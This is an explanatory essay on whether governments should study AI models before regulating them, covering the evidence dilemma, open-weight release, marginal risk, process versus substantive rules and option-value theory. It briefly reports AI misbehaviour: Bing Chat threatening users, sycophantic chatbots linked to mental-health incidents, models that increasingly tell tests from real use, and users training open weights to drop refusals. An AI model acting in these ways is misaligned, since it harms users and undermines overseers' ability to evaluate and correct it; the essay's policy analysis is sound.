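# Whether AI systems should be understood empirically before they are regulated

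## The question and the terms it depends on

AI regulation is the law and official guidance on how companies and others may build, release and use artificial intelligence. By early 2025 the European Union, China and South Korea had passed such laws and Brazil's senate had approved a bill, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). People who agree that AI needs some regulation still disagree about when to write it. Some think governments should study what current AI models are and do before writing binding rules. Others answer that waiting has its own drawbacks, and that some of the evidence will not appear until a rule requires someone to produce it.

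The question is whether legislators must have a description of current AI models before writing rules and, if so, how much description they need and for which rules. Most of the disagreement is over the last two points, since hardly anyone wants legislators to act in ignorance or to wait for complete knowledge.

### Models, weights and release

An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. Developers train it on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour by hand. An AI system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that for a time ran on the model GPT-4. General-purpose models, also known as foundation models, can do many kinds of task, and frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time.

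Frontier AI models improve quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that at the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In December 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the UN General Assembly, cites a study in which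 the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length multiplies by about three to eight in one year and by about eleven to sixty-four in two. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force, so if a study of the best models begins with the first draft of a bill, newer models will have overtaken the ones it describes by the time of the vote.

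Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Each weight sets how strongly one node in the model's network affects another, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, even for a leading model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Developers choose how much access to give outsiders, and Bengio and colleagues divide the options into seven levels. At the first, only the developer can use the model. At the next three, outsiders can use it through a single application, use it through a programming interface, or fine-tune it (train it further) through that interface. The model is closed at all four levels because the developer keeps the weights. From the fifth level on, anyone may download the weights, and the model is open-weight.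 The sixth level adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions. People often call every downloadable model "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with its Llama models.

Publishing a model's weights is the only form of release that the developer cannot reverse. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, repair a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. Once weights are published, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove their copies, which stops many casual users but not someone who has already saved the file and can post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a safer version. Safeguards are weaker from the start, because a user who has the weights can train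 the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it where nobody monitors its use. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could do the same, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

The same features make open-weight models useful. Researchers can examine them directly, hospitals or firms can run them without sending private data to another company, and developers with little money can adapt them to needs such as a language that the large companies neglect. The order of study and rules matters here because a release can't be reversed. Evidence that a published model is dangerous can guide decisions about the next release, but it comes too late to prevent the release of that model.

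Much of the argument about open-weight models concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If a chemistry textbook gives the same instructions as a model, the model's marginal risk on that point is close to zero, however alarming the instructions look. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness. But the measure depends heavily on the baseline. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has urged governments to hold off on new rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI relative to existing computer systems. Bengio and colleagues compare a release with both existing technologies and the AI models already available, so on their baseline each published model lowers the marginal risk of the next one like it.

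Small increments can therefore add up. Suppose, for example, that a regulator allows any release that raises some risk by no more than 2 per cent over its previous level. Ten such releases could raise the risk by about 22 per cent. Marginal risk is a sound measure of what one release changes, but a poor measure of the total risk a society has accepted.

### Three claims about evidence

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can mean three things. The mildest is that evidence should inform rules. Seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "AI policy should be informed by scientific understanding", and Casper and colleagues, who criticise the article sharply, also call evidence indispensable. No serious party to the dispute denies this, but it doesn't settle when to regulate.

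A second claim is that rules should wait for evidence. The seventeen researchers apply this only to "highly committal" policy, where they say evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. That leaves room for lighter measures in the meantime. Casado goes further and would keep to the existing legal regime until the marginal risks are understood.

The third claim, that rules should wait for observed harm, is much more demanding. Few people state it outright, but some arguments depend on it. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, objecting that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the catastrophic kind the bill addressed. That may have been correct, but it counts against a preventive law only if legislatures should not act on a danger before it has harmed someone.

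Someone can accept the second claim and reject the third, because evidence of danger does not have to come from observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom had requested, count prediction, modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence alongside observed harms. They decline to copy medicine, where evidence-based policy has often given priority to randomised trials, because they consider the science of AI too immature for that standard. Their wide definition lets in weak evidence, so the dispute shifts from whether evidence exists to how much weight a given simulation or laboratory test should have.

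Two methods recur in that dispute. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might give it a set of questions about viruses and score the answers. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. An evaluation is generally quicker, but a trial comes closer to measuring marginal risk because it includes a comparison with what people can do using other tools.

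Pre-release testing means evaluating a model's capabilities and safety before its developer makes the model or its weights available. For example, at the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners so that assessors could examine its capabilities. The company released it to the public on 9 July 2026, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #77* (2026).

AI developers have acted without waiting to observe harm. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies required less evidence than proof that a model was dangerous, and even less than proof that it had caused harm.

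### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the difficulty of choosing when to act the "evidence dilemma". The report is a periodic review of research, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments agreed to support at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the January 2025 edition, the work of 96 experts, Bengio wrote that measures taken early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible. The second danger is serious because some risks appear suddenly. Cheating by students with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk appears, the less a government can do by reacting to it and the more it gains from preparing, but nobody can be sure the preparation was needed until the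 risk appears.

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma but described the risks of acting early as more severe. A premature measure might be harmful as well as useless, and it might become entrenched. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stressed the risk of waiting. Policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, it wrote, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. Remarks by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, support both positions. In the announcement of the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, he said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand", and at the launch he advised governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

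The dilemma does not apply equally to every harm. The 2025 edition separated well-established harms from risks for which evidence was gradually emerging. The established harms were scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable outputs and violations of privacy. For these, the demand to wait for observed harm had already been met. However, the extent of some established harms was still unclear. Reports of harm from fake content were common, but reliable figures on its frequency were lacking, and researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations.

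The second list contained large-scale effects on employment, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Experts interpreted the evidence on these risks very differently. Some thought the dangers were decades away, while others expected them within a few years. The evidence changed over the thirteen months between editions, faster for some risks than for others.

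| Risk | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI could do tasks of low and medium difficulty; state-sponsored groups were exploring its use | Criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use AI in their operations |
| Biological attack | One company raised its rating of its best model's risk from "low" to "medium" | Several companies added safeguards because they could not exclude help to novices |
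| Employment | Many economists expected new jobs to offset losses, partly or wholly | No effect on overall employment, but signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current AI lacked the necessary capabilities | Still lacking, but models more often tell a test from real use |

By 2026 Bengio and colleagues placed cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence, so hacking had in effect moved from one list to the other. The case for dangers from future capabilities still rested on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A harm can also appear that was on neither list. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that sycophantic AI, which agrees with users whether or not they are right, had been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

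### Two kinds of rule

The evidence needed to justify a rule depends on what the rule requires. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They compare this to food regulation, where banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. A regulator needs good reason to think an ingredient does harm to justify banning it, but needs only a way to measure what is in the food and a reason for buyers or officials to know to justify the label.

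In AI, a ban on releasing a certain kind of model is a substantive rule, while duties to test, document and report are process rules. Casper and colleagues conclude that limited scientific evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, and that it is a reason to adopt process rules. One of their examples of a process rule is a duty to register any model whose development exceeds a set cost or amount of computing power. Both measures are crude proxies for danger, but registering a harmless model creates only some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban with the same threshold would keep that model off the market.

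Process and substantive rules overlap more than the food example suggests. A requirement to test a model and publish the result is a process rule, but the test becomes part of a substantive rule if an official may forbid release when the result is bad. Casper and colleagues also classify labelling AI-generated content as process regulation, although a compulsory watermark changes the system's output.

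An if-then commitment is a rule or promise that specifies an action now but requires it only if stated evidence appears. For example, if a model passes a given test of skill with pathogens, the developer must add specified safeguards before release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such documents typically take this form. A stricter design requires the developer to show evidence of safety before it releases a model at all. When evidence is missing, the stricter design delays the release, whereas an if-then commitment lets it go ahead until a test result triggers the safeguards.

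## The arguments for studying first and for acting early

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* for studying AI's risks before passing major laws about them (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They presented evidence-based policy as an alternative to two extremes, strong regulation to prevent extreme risks and no regulation at all. They said that "highly committal" policy should need strong evidence, but did not define "highly committal" or say how strong the evidence should be. A ban on publishing model weights would surely count as highly committal and a duty to report accidents probably would not, but a compulsory safety test could be classed either way. People who accept the principle can therefore disagree about most of the rules now under discussion.

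### The case for studying first

The argument for studying AI systems before regulating them has three premises: the science of AI risk is weak, a badly aimed rule does harm, and a bad rule is hard to get rid of. Hardly anyone disputes that the science is weak. For example, the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both singled out models by the computing power used to train them, and Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the chosen thresholds.

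They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good, but gave no example. Casado, the investor, points to proposals for "backdoors" in phones and encryption, which would give the police access but might weaken security. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to laws that label a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, "high-risk". They argue that the tasks within one field range from deciding a person's claim to reading scanned text, so a rule for the whole field treats trivial uses like serious ones.

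The claim that bad rules last has mixed support. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues warns that early policy choices can have lasting effects because later choices have to build on them. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer using the pen name prof serious, explains one way this could happen. Engineers design their systems around a rule, and repealing the rule is then easier than rebuilding the systems. But US courts and officials eventually undid the government's restrictions on encryption software, and President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI about fifteen months after President Biden signed it. Executive orders are easier to undo than statutes, though, because a president can revoke them without the legislature. The claim is therefore strongest for statutes that shape how engineers build AI, and weak for a duty to file reports.

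If all three premises hold, a government that waits keeps its choices open, an advantage that economists call option value. But the same reasoning counts against any irreversible act by a developer, such as releasing a model's weights. Someone who opposes a ban because it would be hard to undo should also worry about such a release.

Bommasani and colleagues did not propose simply to wait. They set four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

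- a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of each
- a taxonomy of possible policies
- a "blueprint" that matches policies to conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm.

The article also says that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risk, that a registry of capable models might be useful, and that someone should collect reports of harm after release. People who cite it as a reason for delay tend to leave out these points.

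Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, cites the academics as a "highly respected collection" of experts to support his broader demand, which covers any departure from existing law. But he uses "marginal risk" differently. The academics compare AI with existing technology such as search engines, whereas Casado means a new class of risk that calls for a "paradigmatic shift in policy", such as the internet worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. If AI doubled the number of successful frauds, the marginal risk would be large in the academics' sense, but fraud is an old class of risk, so under Casado's definition there might be no reason for a new rule.

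Casado mainly cites false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but he wrote that far stronger models had since been used for years with minimal effect on security threats. Commentators also feared that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) would skew the 2024 US presidential election, and he knew of no meaningful case. These failed predictions are a good reason to trust the forecasters less, but they provide little evidence about later models. By February 2026, criminal groups were actively using AI in their attacks. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado, a venture capitalist, said on stage that someone in his profession clearly has a bias and should not drive the conversation, although he had been driving the conversation about SB 1047.

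### Whether governments can use probabilities of catastrophe

Some people want restrictions on AI because they think it has a substantial chance of causing human extinction. Narayanan, who also signed the 2024 article, and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of that chance.

They look for a method that could justify the numbers to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid that nobody has seen strike, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will control it.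 That leaves personal judgement, and even well-informed people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
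|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Skilled forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Forecasters' track records can't settle the matter for rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her floor affects only one forecast in a hundred, and barely worsens her score even there.

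The floor, ε, is 0.01 here. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, her average score is worse by an amount on the order of ε². Under the Brier rule, which uses the squared error, the gap is on the order of ε³. Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so making it smaller than the gap takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule, or a trillion. These numbers are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the random variation would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule, though that is still far more than any person answers.

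One political argument against restricting AI early is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants the state to restrict AI must therefore justify the risk estimate behind the restriction, while opponents need not prove that the risk is small. Proponents of this argument still support policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

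A reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a confident forecast about an event without precedent. The reader also asked why a policy must do good if the risk is negligible but need not do good if the risk is high. Both points are fair. The essay gives good reasons to ignore a figure such as 3 per cent, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

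Other replies are less successful. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress and object only to forecasts of extinction. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes a better argument, that people can sometimes foresee a disaster that has never happened before. Geologists were reasonably confident that Mount St. Helens was about to erupt after more than a century of quiet. But they understood volcanoes, and the dispute is over whether anyone understands AI well enough to make a similar prediction. The example does show that a government can act on a credible warning without first assigning it a probability.

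### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that the science is weak. They add that it is biased, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will keep neglecting the same problems.

One bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could not learn which technical or management decisions led to it. According to Casper and colleagues, developers commonly shared their code and methods before 2020 but have since become much more selective.

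Research is also biased towards what is easy to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train it to stop. Subtler prejudice, in the associations a model makes and the words it chooses, is harder to detect and often survives the training. Some standard tests don't measure what their designers intended. One review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many harmlessness tests mostly tracked a model's general ability.

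A good track record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes had led engineers to neglect warnings. A long run without disaster is evidence that disasters are infrequent, but it is poor evidence about a failure that needs an unusual combination of conditions, or about a new model that can do things its predecessors could not.

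Researchers' backgrounds also affect what they study. A test designed in the United States may cover race and gender but omit caste, which matters greatly in India. In a study of 100 prominent machine-learning papers, the values authors expressed were overwhelmingly about performance. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2022 study of 100 such papers, which found that only 2 per cent mentioned any possible negative effect.

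The most contentious bias comes from money. Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Casper and colleagues compare the situation with that of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which paid for research and then called for more of it to delay regulation. The 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it counts a single old grant the same as a current salary and does not measure how far industry ties changed researchers' findings.

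Other biases make AI look more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often enter AI research because they believe AI will transform the world, and that people who believe this more readily believe it could destroy the world. Hiscott notes that some company leaders stress the dangers of their own products, perhaps so that regulators will turn to them for guidance. If the evidence errs in both directions, a government cannot correct it by assuming that the true risk is higher than the published one. It needs better evidence, which is what Casper and colleagues recommend.

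In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control over the information regulators receive.

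The result addresses only part of the charge, because a count of citations cannot show which comments regulators followed or what research companies fund or withhold. Earlier research on US rulemaking found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A university's comment may also cite many studies that a technology company paid for.

### How process rules produce evidence, and what they cost

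Casper and colleagues base their case for adopting process rules at once on how companies behave when no law makes them document risks. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down a product's dangers, because an injured customer's lawyer can obtain the document and show it to a jury. Companies have lost cases this way. A firm that looks hard for dangers and records them can therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never looked.

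A duty to document requires every developer to produce an account of its risks and precautions, which officials can read in full and the public in edited form. If a court can also compare a developer's account with those of its competitors, the developer has a reason to match the best practice in the industry. Casper and colleagues call for fifteen kinds of measure like this.

Casper and colleagues expect the objection that their proposals would burden developers. They reply that process rules are far lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed themselves to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments and staged releases. This is a good answer for those three companies, but a university group or a start-up has made no such promise and has fewer people to do the work. A threshold that confined the duties to frontier developers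 would exempt most of these smaller groups. The paper gives no cost figures, so readers can't tell from it how heavy the full set of rules would be.

Some of the measures burden developers more than others. Registering a model requires only a form, while an independent risk assessment requires skilled staff, access to the model and enough time to test it, and a developer may have to delay a release until the assessors finish. Documentation rules also create legal risk. They change a company's behaviour partly because a court may use the documents against it, so the rules that work best will also expose developers to the most liability. That liability may be justified, but it is a burden beyond the paperwork.

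The other objection is that process rules lead to overreach, because the information they produce will encourage later restrictions or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if people found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from knowing about the products it uses. This is a strong answer to supporters of evidence-based policy, who can hardly object to evidence because it might change policy. It is weaker against the worry that an agency set up to receive test results could later gain the power to forbid releases, perhaps after a scare and with little new evidence. A legislature can reduce that danger by requiring a new law for any such power.

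prof serious raises a different problem. Uncertainty about a technology leads governments to restrict it, the restrictions prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, and the continuing uncertainty then justifies the restrictions. This is a good argument against a ban, because nobody can observe the effects of a use that nobody may try. It has little force against a duty to report, which adds to the evidence. A broader worry of the same writer does apply to reporting duties: governments may take false comfort from having passed a law and stop looking for undramatic problems.

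### The dispute over undisclosed interests

Casper and colleagues also accused some of the seventeen academics of hiding their business interests. The original 2024 article listed only universities and research institutes as affiliations, but Casper and colleagues said five of the academics also had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others were co-founders of firms including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the academics added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name those academics or the companies.

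The charge was justified as a matter of disclosure, because readers of a political statement need to know who might profit from it. Readers could tell from the note that interests existed, but not how to take account of them. The charge is much weaker as an argument against the article's conclusions. Twelve of the authors were not among the five, and whether the science is weak and whether rules last do not depend on who makes the claim. A company might also gain from heavy regulation that smaller competitors could not afford.

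All seventeen authors and three new colleagues published a longer statement in the journal *Science* in July 2025, this time with a list of their outside positions. The list named World Labs for Fei-Fei Li, Databricks and Anyscale for Ion Stoica, and Together AI for Percy Liang, three of the people Casper and colleagues had singled out. It also included company ties for authors they had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time employment at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia.

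### How far the two camps have converged

The *Science* article also moved closer to Casper and colleagues on substance. In 2024 the academics had listed questions about transparency for further study, including what developers should disclose and to whom. In 2025 they recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials. They also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal action when they probe models in good faith. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they cited the paper by Casper and colleagues. In that paper, Casper and colleagues had already thanked Bommasani and Dawn Song, another of the seventeen, for discussions.

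In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called for "evidence-seeking policies" and for judging every AI policy partly by its effect on the supply of evidence. They supported transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, arguing that these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

More recent defenders of studying first have moved in the same direction, sometimes further than they seem to realise. prof serious proposes an observatory that would examine how people use AI, receive reports of accidents and near misses, and alert bodies with the power to change a system or restrict its use. Companies have little reason to report their own near misses unless the law requires it. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, want a standardised,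 independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, and verification also requires someone with a right to inspect.

Casado's position is therefore the clear outlier, since a new reporting duty for AI developers would itself depart from existing law. Few of the others still argue that governments should understand AI before writing any binding rules.

### What remains in dispute

The camps still differ over testing. The *Science* article recommends that governments "incentivize" evaluation before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require it and have an independent party conduct it. Developers can decline an incentive, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline.

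The two sides differ more sharply over restrictions meant to prevent harm that AI has not yet caused. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They doubt that restricting who can obtain powerful AI would achieve much, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more than those months, they argue, governments would then have to license new models and limit the publication of weights.

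Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences wherever an attack might occur, such as by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software or by checking orders for synthetic DNA. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI, so the money is not wasted if the predictions about AI are wrong. But the defences are slow to build. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has a poor record of building them, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. A delay of a few months can help a good deal, but it does very little unless defenders use the time to repair their systems.

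Other experts want action before the harm shows up in the data. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now" on AI's economic effects, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could put many people out of work. Thompson and the two computer scientists see average economic growth and low unemployment as signs that AI has so far affected the economy like earlier technologies. These views are compatible, because current employment figures reflect the AI that firms have already adopted, and the economists are worried about AI that firms have yet to adopt.

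Someone must also decide when the evidence is good enough. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the largest annual meeting of AI researchers, should organise the search for agreement. He bases this on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists settle on wording through repeated discussion and state where they still disagree. He recognises that technology companies help fund NeurIPS and employ many attendees, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem. Speed is a bigger difficulty, because the climate panel has completed only six assessments in 37 years, and at that rate a consensus on AI would describe models that developers had long since replaced.

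The 2024 blueprint was meant to avoid such delays by settling the response before people agree on the risk. An article in *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, points out that this amounts to a set of if-then commitments, which people can accept whether or not they expect disaster. By July 2025, however, the academics had still named no capability that should trigger a response, and they left matching evidence to action for future work. The *Transformer* article suggests that those who call for evidence but refuse to name a trigger may only want to prevent regulation. A more charitable explanation is that nobody yet knew which test results should count. The article accepts that this was unknown, so it proposes that the law make companies adopt and keep such commitments without dictating their content. It argues against waiting because the law might take another 24 months if legislators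 start work only after a model crosses a danger threshold.

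## The theory of deciding before or after learning

Long before anyone proposed to regulate AI, economists, lawyers and scholars of technology were arguing about whether to act before the evidence is available. In most of their theories, the value of waiting depends on whether the decision is reversible and whether the missing evidence will emerge if nobody uses the technology.

### Collingridge's dilemma

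The evidence dilemma is a modern version of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. A society can control a technology fairly easily in its early stages, but it does not yet know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time it does know, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built it into products and come to depend on them. That dependence also makes the technology hard to control.

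Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma and did not conclude that regulators must always be too early or too late. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with these remedies. He wanted societies to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice turns out badly. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure. Many small units may be less efficient than a few large ones, but they let a society change course more quickly.

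By this standard, a closed model has a fairly low control cost, at least until many customers depend on it, while published weights have a very high one. The standard applies to rules as well as releases. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay on governing AI, argues along similar lines that governments should build regulatory capacity now, whether or not they later need it.

Collingridge also thought that competition between firms or countries makes control harder, because rivals put their effort into improving one design and stop exploring others. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over decisions. Collingridge also doesn't explain how much a government should give up for the flexible decisions he recommends.

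### Option value

Two 1974 economics papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed decisions that cannot be reversed. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of the road with the expected value of the forest. But a planner who spares the forest can still build the road later, after learning what the forest is worth, while the forest cannot be brought back once the road is built. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

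The exact term for this kind of option value is "quasi-option value". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives three conditions for it in its chapter *Quasi-option value*: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. If no amount of study will resolve the uncertainty, delay gains nothing. Even when all three conditions hold, the irreversible choice may still be the right one, because its benefits may outweigh the drawback of irreversibility. The size of that drawback varies a great deal. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, people valued a year's delay to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up.

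Precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD's example is climate change, where a government cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that occurs while it waits. Acting and waiting therefore each have an option value, and the larger one should count for more.

The prospect of better science can be a reason for either caution or delay. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied harms that depend on total exposure over time, as with asbestos or greenhouse gases. If scientists will soon know more, people have a reason to postpone sacrifices that may prove unnecessary. But having to adjust to whatever the scientists find also makes people's future less certain, and cautious people respond by reducing their exposure now. In the model, the second effect outweighs the first only if "prudence", the tendency to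 save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. Gollier and colleagues call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". A government therefore can't justify early action or delay just because research is under way.

Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the planner does. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann called this "independent learning" and contrasted it with "dependent learning", where only the development itself produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether the seabed holds enough oil to be worth extracting. In such a case, the need to learn is a reason for some development. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of forest plants without anyone cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent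 learning was the more common case in environmental decisions. Where learning does depend on development, they wrote, a planner must ask how much development it takes, because a few exploratory wells may answer the question without opening the whole coast to drilling.

### The precautionary principle

Diplomats and lawyers tried to settle the question with a general rule, the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one. The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains the weak form. It bars governents from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, produced in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials and environmental activists, is much stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health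 or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

Applied to AI, the Rio version would let a government require safety tests before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. The Wingspread version would keep the model off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe.

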